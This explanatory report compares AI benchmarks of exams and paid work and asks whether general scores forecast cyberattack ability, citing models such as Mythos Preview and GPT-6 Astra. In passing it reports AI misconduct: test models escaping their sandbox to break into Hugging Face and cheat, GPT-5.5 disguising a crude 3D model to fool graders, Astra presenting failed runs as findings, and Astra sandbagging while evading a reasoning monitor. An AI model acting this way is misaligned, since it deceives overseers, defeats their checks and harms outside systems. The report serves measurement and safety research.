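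Building a harder test takes experts in the threat. Kan and colleagues say it takes knowledge of finance or cybersecurity to write a task in that field that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time. Without that knowledge, a task may be hard only because it is unfair, a fault they find in several popular benchmarks. A dangerous model could score low on an unfair test and look safe.

Testers also have to turn a score into an estimate of risk. To do this, they have to specify the harm, who is attempting it, what that person already has, which obstacle the AI removes and which ones remain. Musheno recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can achieve with and without the model. For three threats, that makes 24 combinations, many of which testers may have to repeat when a better model comes out. By contrast, a developer can run most general benchmarks automatically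 on every new version.

Even a careful test can't fully imitate a classified network or an advanced laboratory. Musheno notes that AI greatly improved novices' written plans for recovering a virus, but a trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on whether people completed the work. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The cheating would have made their test scores unreliable, but the break-in was strong evidence that they could hack.

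## Why exam scores and paid-work scores disagree

Tests of real paid work are slower and more expensive to run than exams, because someone has to judge the results as a customer would. Their scores also differ greatly from exam scores. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten mental abilities in the AGI score, but completed fewer than 2% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, helped create both measures, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of both papers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that the AGI score describes one well-educated person, while the market for remote work combines the skills of many specialists. Most well-educated adults would also fail to model a ring in 3D or animate an advertisement for a client. A reader can therefore consistently accept both figures and use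 them for different purposes.

The table compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, with three tests of paid work. GDPval, from OpenAI, gives the share of comparisons in which an expert judged the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives the automation rate, which is the share of freelance projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. Epoch AI's test of its own jobs gives the average share of requirements that a model met. Dates are for the first work result shown, and a dash means no comparable figure.

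| Model | Date | ECI | GDPval | RLI | Epoch AI's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 150 | 39% | 1.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 71% | 2.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 85% | 6.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | – | 8.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | about 163 | – | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 166 | – | – | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 169 | – | – | 65% |
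| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – | – | below employee standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 174 | – | – | below employee standard |

The October ECI scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the Fable 5.2 score comes from Epoch AI's brief of November 11. Fable 5's score is the middle of its 90% interval in Epoch AI's September data. Small differences in this column mean little. Lee gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, two or three points below the October figures.

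The largest gap in the table is between two tests of paid work. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Differences between exams and paid work can't explain this gap, so it needs a separate explanation.

### GDPval

Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published GDPval in 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks, as listed by O*NET, are mostly digital.

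Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and produced a finished example for each task. A typical task asks for a document, spreadsheet or slide deck and supplies the files needed to make it. A second expert from the same occupation sees the AI's version and the professional's without knowing which is which, and decides whether the AI's is better, as good or worse. The AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

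Wages determine which occupations are in the test, but each occupation counts equally in the score, so a score of 85% does not mean that AI could do work worth 85% of wages. Ties also count toward the AI's score, so an AI that performs as well as people can score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, the AI scores 60%.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led, winning or tying 48% of comparisons, and GPT-5 had 39%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and 85% for GPT-5.5, so by this measure AI went from losing most comparisons to winning or tying most of them in well under a year.

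Kan and colleagues had GDPval in mind, among other tests, when they argued against choosing fields by their share of the economy. The high price of the best models is a good reason to choose other fields when forecasting AI revenue. Price matters less when measuring ability, because a task that costs too much to do with AI today may be cheap next year.

### The Remote Labor Index

For the RLI, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some projects from elsewhere. They checked 550 candidates and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

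The AI receives the brief and the files and must produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale. The AI fails if a reasonable client would not accept its work. It succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and it gets the top mark if its work is better overall.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of their reliability than it appears, because nearly every project in the first round failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be a better measure of reliability once AI succeeds more often.

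The automation rate counts a $20 logo the same as a $10,000 architectural project. Mazeika and colleagues also define "dollars earned", the total price of the projects an AI completes. Dollars earned is closer to a wage share, but a few large commissions dominate it, since the average price of $633 is more than three times the median.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, about double the next-best model. That score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*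 now gives 15.8%, which would be about 38 of the 240 projects. This is also the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard.

With so few projects, small differences in score could be due to chance. GPT-5's 1.7% is four projects, and GPT-5.2's 2.5% is six. Fable 5's lead is too large to be chance, but if the projects are a random sample of such work, its true rate could be from about 11% to 21%.

Part of the rise since October 2025 also comes from how evaluators ran the models. The first systems could spend up to $30 on each project. In July, models could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved one. The update has no scores for older models under these conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models. The whole increase still counts if the aim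 is to measure what customers can buy.

Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, rates the index "Not enough info" in its review *Remote Labor Index*. The index's creators publish only ten of the projects, to keep the others out of training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the briefs are fair.

### Why the two work tests differ

The most obvious difference is the size of the job. Many GDPval tasks require a single file, which the instructions describe precisely. An RLI project may require a 3D model, a set of matching images and a technical drawing of the same object. In Scale AI's analysis of failures in the first round, 36% of failed projects were incomplete and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next (a project could fail for several reasons). A task with one file gives an AI system fewer chances to make these mistakes.

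Graders also judge the AI's work differently in the two tests, though both compare it with a professional's. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two versions, so an AI can win with flawed work if the professional's version is worse. An RLI evaluator must also decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. One serious fault, such as a video that stops halfway, can make a project fail however good the rest is.

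The mix of fields may matter even more. GDPval is mostly office work, while the RLI has a lot of design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modeling. The RLI leaves out some of the work that suits AI best, such as back-end software development, which Mazeika and colleagues excluded because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser. They also excluded work that depends on talking to clients, such as tutoring, which might have been hard for AI.

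Differences in the mix of tasks could explain a large gap between scores. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 80% of writing and spreadsheet tasks and 2% of video and 3D tasks. It would score about 72% on a test with 90% writing and spreadsheet tasks and 10% video and 3D tasks, but about 10% if those proportions were reversed. The actual results partly fit this explanation. Report writing and data retrieval were among the few kinds of project that early systems completed, but so were sound effects and logos, which are not typical office work.

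GDPval has the better selection of occupations for estimating a wage share, but the RLI has the better standard for deciding whether AI can do the job. Mazeika and colleagues read GDPval as evidence that AI can help professionals with parts of their work, and say it does not measure whether AI can complete a whole project. AI could therefore score 85% on GDPval even if very few clients could replace a freelancer with it.

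### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI's own tests have an advantage over both of these because Epoch knows exactly what it expects of its employees. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then built a larger test. Mantell and Stewart describe how six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

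*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two tied at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard.

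It is easy to read 65% as meaning that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and the AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

chance of acceptable work = (chance of meeting one requirement)^20

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, and a manager might accept work with a small fault, but the calculation still shows why a model can meet most of the requirements and rarely produce finished work. This could change suddenly, because improving from 90% to 99% on each requirement raises the model's success rate from one in eight to four in five.

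But the easiest requirements tend to come first. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch AI's eleven tasks come from one research organization, so they can't represent office work in general. The researchers also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If they keep removing tasks that AI masters, the test will always show that AI can't do the remaining ones. Tracking automation over time would require keeping the solved tasks in the total.

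### What exams leave out

Exam questions supply almost everything needed to answer them, while a worker has to find out what the client or manager wants. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-5 shorter versions of GDPval instructions that left out some of the context, and the model did worse. But extra information doesn't always help. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still didn't infer the standard behind them. It made a chart too crowded to read easily, while the designer who did the same task made a simple one.

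The length of the work explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In programming, AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the RLI, but found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. AI could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours.

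Video game results are also evidence that length is not the main obstacle. Slay the Spire is a strategy game that requires a long series of connected decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, while operating the game on screen without help. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Models can evidently keep going for a long time when the goal is clear and the game shows whether they have won.

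The scores may disagree because the quality of paid work is often hard to check. A computer can grade a mathematics answer or run a program, so developers can train a model on millions of such problems and reward correct answers. Judging whether an animation looks professional is harder to automate. In the first round of the RLI, poor quality was the most common fault, affecting 46% of failed projects. Examples included drawings that looked like a child's.

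The Center for AI Safety found out how hard this kind of grading is when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that could open each project in the right software and inspect it. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older systems was close to the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the AI judge |
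|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it rated their work much too highly. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a crude 3D model by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes. Training models to satisfy such judges may produce work that looks better than it is. Any paid-work score that relies on an AI grader deserves suspicion until people have checked a sample.

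Hong and colleagues also blame training aimed at particular tests, which they compare to teaching a student for the SAT. This surely happens, but Ho and colleagues checked the benchmarks that developers advertise and found no clear sign of a large effect. The way researchers choose exams may matter as much. They pick questions that separate this year's models from last year's, whether or not those questions resemble paid work. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but few paid workers could solve any of its mathematics problems or would ever need to.

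### A disagreement about difficulty

Some of the apparent conflict may come from the difficulty of the tests. The ECI's S-shaped curve is almost flat near zero, so models can improve for a long time while their scores on a very hard test hardly change. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025. When evaluators compared two AI systems' work directly, newer systems usually did better, though almost none of the work was good enough for a client.

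If the RLI behaved like an ordinary benchmark, a model with an ECI of 174, such as Fable 5.2, would complete about 63% of the projects. This rough estimate comes from a curve through the scores of GPT-5 (ECI 150, automation rate 1.7%) and Fable 5 (ECI about 163, automation rate 15.8%). The curve has a slope of 0.19, a little less than that of the original ARC-AGI, and reaches 50% at an ECI of about 171.

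This forecast is unreliable. The uncertainty in Fable 5's ECI alone allows anything from 40% to 90%, and the better conditions in July exaggerate the slope, which probably makes these figures too high. But the forecast does offer a way to test the two views. If models with an ECI of 174 complete around half of the projects, exams and paid work were measuring much the same ability, and the freelance projects were just harder. If they complete 20%, paid work requires something that general scores don't measure.

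There is already evidence on both sides. The Center for AI Safety wrote in July that agents were weakest at operating graphical software, which many of the projects require. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about half the time its previous model took to score 65.7%. But the leading models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard, which suggests that their judgment is improving more slowly than their exam results.

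### From ability to economic effects

Even the RLI's 15.8% looks large compared with what has happened in the economy. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, although company payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. Berger treats a drop of that size as ordinary monthly noise. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute is more worried, pointing in *A weakening labor market* to slowing wage growth and to revisions that removed 78,000 jobs from the two previous months.

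Neither reading is consistent with mass unemployment caused by AI. If AI had put even 1% of US employees out of work and none had found another job, about 1.6 million more people would be unemployed, and the unemployment rate would be almost a percentage point higher. A national figure could still miss harm to particular groups. For example, employers seem to be hiring young workers less often for jobs exposed to AI.

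Freelancing should show AI's effects early, since a client can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. *Work at the Frontier*, a study of Upwork by OpenAI and Upwork, found in November 2026 that demand was moving between kinds of work and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies gain from the impression that AI creates work, but the finding is plausible. When AI makes part of a project cheaper, a client may order a bigger project instead of paying less.

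The cost of checking is probably one of the main reasons for the delay. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If 16% of attempts are good enough and the person has to redo the others from scratch, the average job takes

2 + 0.84 × 10 = 10.4 hours

The AI has made the work slower. It saves time only when more than 20% of attempts succeed, and at 50% the average time falls to seven hours. People can often repair a bad draft, so AI may be worth using at a lower success rate. The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic's estimate of AI's boost to productivity growth fell so much once the estimate accounted for failed tasks.

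Price can also delay adoption. The $150 limit for Fable 5 is three-quarters of what the median RLI client paid a person, and doesn't include the cost of checking the result. Employers also need time to connect AI to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Such delays may partly explain the shallow AI use that Bick and colleagues found.

Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic effects to grow as it reaches an acceptable standard on more tasks, because people can then stop redoing its work. If they are right, the gap between ability and use could close quickly for some tasks after years of little change. Employment and productivity figures would then reflect what AI can do only after a delay, and anyone who waited for them before preparing safeguards would have little time left.

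A low automation rate is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, because an employer has to check every piece of work and pay for the failures, while a criminal can often discard failed attempts with little loss. A system that succeeds 16% of the time has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts at the same job would usually help less, since a model that can't operate the necessary software will fail every time.

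## Do general scores predict cyberattack ability?

The competing measures are easier to compare on cyberattacks than on any other danger, because researchers have tested dozens of models for this ability. In 2026, two companies held back new models because of their ability to attack other people's software. A useful warning must be right about direction (which models are more dangerous), timing (when the danger arrives) and size (how big the change is). A measure can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

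### Correlations across models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined the results into one score per model. It also tested the models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Scores on the cybersecurity questions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with general ability. (The paper prints this as −0.86 because it treats hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.) The computing power used in training predicted these scores equally well.

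That is a close relationship. By comparison, pairs of their general tests had an average correlation of only 0.68, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82.

But the models differed enormously. The smallest had half a billion parameters and others had more than 100 times as many. As with the correlations between benchmarks, the relationship would be weaker among similar models, and a standard formula shows by how much:

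correlation among similar models = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the full group, and *u* is the spread of the similar models' general scores divided by the spread of the full group's. If leading models' general scores vary a third as much as those of the 26 models did, a correlation of 0.86 falls to about 0.49. Also, WMDP tests what a model knows, and a model can know a lot about hacking without being able to break into a computer system.

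### A forecast that came true early

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used general ability to predict results on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. Their measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The forecast had two steps:

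general rating = a × release date + b

Cybench score = S-curve of (c × general rating + d)

The first step assumes that the best models' ratings rise in a straight line. The second uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past results from 38 models and six other benchmarks, none of them about cybersecurity. Forecasting through a general score gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for forecasting benchmark scores directly from dates.

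| | Forecast in February 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% with simple software, 66% with the best available | 55% by September 2025, 89% by November 2025 |
| Date of first score above 90% | December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2026, with a score of 100% |

The 55% score is Claude Sonnet 4.5's and comes from TakeoverBench, a website that tracks such results. The two higher scores, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, come from Anthropic, so some of the rise in late 2025 may be due to a different test setup. Anthropic also ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. If both models had failed the other five, Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78%, well above the forecast, and Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5%, just short of the 90% mark.

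Scores rose steeply, as forecast, but faster than expected. Models passed 90% in about 12 months instead of the predicted 22, which was earlier than the forecast's 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because they fitted the method almost entirely to models from before reasoning training became common, and general scores rose faster afterward. The error may therefore lie in the first step, which predicts general ability from the date, rather than in the link between general ability and hacking.

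Cybench was also limited as a warning because it could not distinguish between models that scored 100%. Opus 4.6 reached that score in February 2026, and its far more dangerous successor matched it two months later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

That successor was Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so that they could secure important software. Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained the model to attack software, and called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Claw Times).

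If that is right, a company can build a dangerous model without intending to, and a measure of general progress should reflect some of the danger. It does not settle whether abilities rise together for "deep" or "contingent" reasons, because Anthropic had trained its models heavily for programming, and much of a programmer's work is finding out why software fails.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using the same method as Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months).

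Part of the dispute came from confusing two versions of the model. An early snapshot performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and some critics had seen only that snapshot's results. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. The difference also didn't show on the older benchmarks, because both models scored close to full marks on them.

The model's general score also rose faster than usual. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, based mostly on internal benchmarks, and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the faster period is assumed to begin. For a rough comparison with the cyber result, if it began with Opus 4.6 in February, two months at those speeds would put Mythos Preview about two to seven months ahead of the old general trend. If it began with Opus 4.5 in November, even the lowest ratio would put the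 model about four months ahead.

These figures overlap with the 3 to 13 months for cyberattack ability, so it is not clear that the model's hacking ability grew faster than its general ability. Both estimates are imprecise. The error bars on the model's general score were very wide because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for it.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploit writing than for finding flaws. When Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

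| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | 157 exploited | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws in a web browser component) | 21 fully exploited | None for any other model with the same software |

Every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly complete the later stages. A modest general improvement can have this effect when a task has many stages, just as it can when a paid job has many requirements. A general score would show the improvement in single steps but little of the change in finished exploits.

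Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws on which the best models still had room to improve. The main evidence is the number of flaws that organizations disclose. According to Mantell and Stewart, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

Better models are one possible reason the organizations found more flaws. Another is that they searched much harder, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. One startup showed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as evidence of the new model's skill.

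The software library curl is a fairer test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had not found any new types of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. The model's skill at writing exploits helps it avoid false alarms, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

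### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, prompted by tests from the previous few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and described Astra as the first model to receive it. The company had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

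OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives the grounds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data, so it built a version of the benchmark with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%.

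OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any advice. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, though that copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

An outside company, Irregular, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest and had no success against fully hardened targets. Success on one browser and one operating system is weak evidence that Astra can successfully attack "many" well-protected systems, so a strict reader could dispute the Critical rating. The rating is easier to defend as a precaution, because people who spend longer with a model often get more out of it than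 its first testers did.

Whether a general score would have predicted Astra's cyberattack ability depends on the score. OpenAI's launch tables include results on ExploitGym and the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The ECI figures below are the same ones given earlier for these models.

| Model | Intelligence Index | ECI | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
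| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 169 | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 166 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | – | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | about 163 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | – | 22.0% |

Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and behind all three Claude models, yet it was clearly the best at writing exploits. Across the five models, the rank correlation between Intelligence Index and ExploitGym scores is −0.2. But the three models with ECI scores rank in the same order on the ECI as on ExploitGym.

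Five models are too few for firm conclusions, and differences in how each company's models ran the test may have affected the results. Still, the comparison illustrates how the correlation Ren and colleagues found can disappear among models from the same few months.

The Cyber-ECI gives similar results to the general ECI. Mantell and Stewart give both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a Cyber-ECI of 171 and a general ECI of 169. Both scales put GPT-5 at 150, so the two models are 21 points above it in cybersecurity and 19 points above it on the general scale. Some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

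Mythos Preview's Cyber-ECI was 165, so the best score rose by six points between April and September. That is about 14 points a year, the same as the recent pace of the general index. Astra became the first model rated Critical during a period of ordinary progress, so an alarm set to go off only for scores well above the trend could have missed Astra.

### Paid work at the same dates

Wage-based measures showed little in April. Researchers do not repeat their exposure ratings for each new model, and tests of real projects gave mixed results. GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, did well on GDPval but completed few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

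Anthropic also judged whether Mythos Preview could replace employees. Only one of 18 surveyed staff members thought the model could already stand in for a junior researcher or engineer, and the company concluded that it was not close to replacing senior ones. Measured by its ability to replace workers, the model gave no reason for concern, but Anthropic explains in the same document that it would not release the model generally because it was considered too dangerous.

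By September, Claude Fable 5 had completed more than twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-5.5, though the index has no published score for Astra. In Epoch AI's test of its own jobs, Astra still did not produce acceptable work on any task. A company that waited until AI could do a whole job to its usual standard would have had no warning from either model's results.

A more promising idea was to watch software work alone, since hacking draws on programming. OpenAI's tables allow a test of it.

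| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *Programming* | | |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode (extended) | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Moving databases between systems | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| *Cybersecurity* | | |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Analyzing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Exploits for recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

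Astra's scores barely changed on two of the four programming tests and rose by about 20 points on the other two. Those gains were a good reason to test it for hacking ability, but someone who followed only the first two tests might have thought it a minor update. Programming scores can therefore prompt a closer look, but they don't show how dangerous a model is.

### Direction, timing and size

General scores are most reliable for predicting the overall trend in cyberattack ability. Over a year or more, models with higher general scores have also been better at attacking software, and no source here describes a model that became one of the best at hacking while remaining mediocre at everything else. Among models released within a few months of each other, which one appears more capable can depend on the index used. Results on paid work also rose during 2026, but they would have been little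 help in identifying the dangerous models.

The timing of advances is harder to predict. The Cybench forecast's date for a score above 90% was ten months too late. Extending the Cyber-ECI's trend in March 2026 would have predicted a model as capable as Mythos Preview around November, seven months too late. Trends in direct tests are no better than trends in general scores at predicting a jump in the next model.

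Testing the model itself works better but leaves less time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public notice about the model. It had an earlier sign in February, when it first treated a model as High for cybersecurity.

Direct tests would also fail if a model hid its abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed by choice. A general score could help, because a developer would have reason to suspect a low hacking score from a model that was excellent at programming and reasoning.

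None of the broad measures showed how large the change was. One reason is that a steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise in success at a particular task. CyScenarioBench, another test by Irregular, measures whether models can carry out long attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 29% for Mythos Preview. Astra scored 59%. Astra is only six points above Mythos Preview on the Cyber-ECI, but on a benchmark with the same slope as the original ARC-AGI (0.21), six points would raise a score from 29% to 59%.

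The potential damage grows even faster. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money Claude models could steal in simulated attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. The amount doubled about every 1.1 months until Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months after that. Mythos Preview could take $35 million. The latest version of the test has only 12 targets, so a few valuable ones strongly affect the total. But the general index rose by about one point a month over the same period, and nobody could have inferred these sums from it.

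### How soon open-weight models follow

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users or withdraw it, so a warning that a released model is dangerous comes too late to restrict it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' ability to attack computer systems since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best open models with earlier closed ones, which people can use only through the developer.

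AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need more than ten years of experience. The second is a set of simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so success on them does not prove that a model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

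On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the long attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Open models were therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long attacks than short tasks. The gap may be larger on long attacks because developers of open models train more for well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects, and the short tasks are more like those benchmarks.

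GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 for one long attempt on a simulated network, compared with $85 for either of the Claude models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. The open models' safeguards did little to stop AISI, which got around the occasional refusal by asking again.

These comparisons involve closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If open models lagged by four to seven months, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In late October, Mantell and Stewart gave the best open model, GLM-5.3, a Cyber-ECI of 160, five points below Mythos Preview.

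If open models gain 14 points a year, they would close that gap in early 2027 and reach Astra's level by the summer. The first date fits what Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026, that models like Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Both dates assume that open models improve at the usual pace, which the best closed models exceeded in April.

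## Do general scores predict help with biological weapons?

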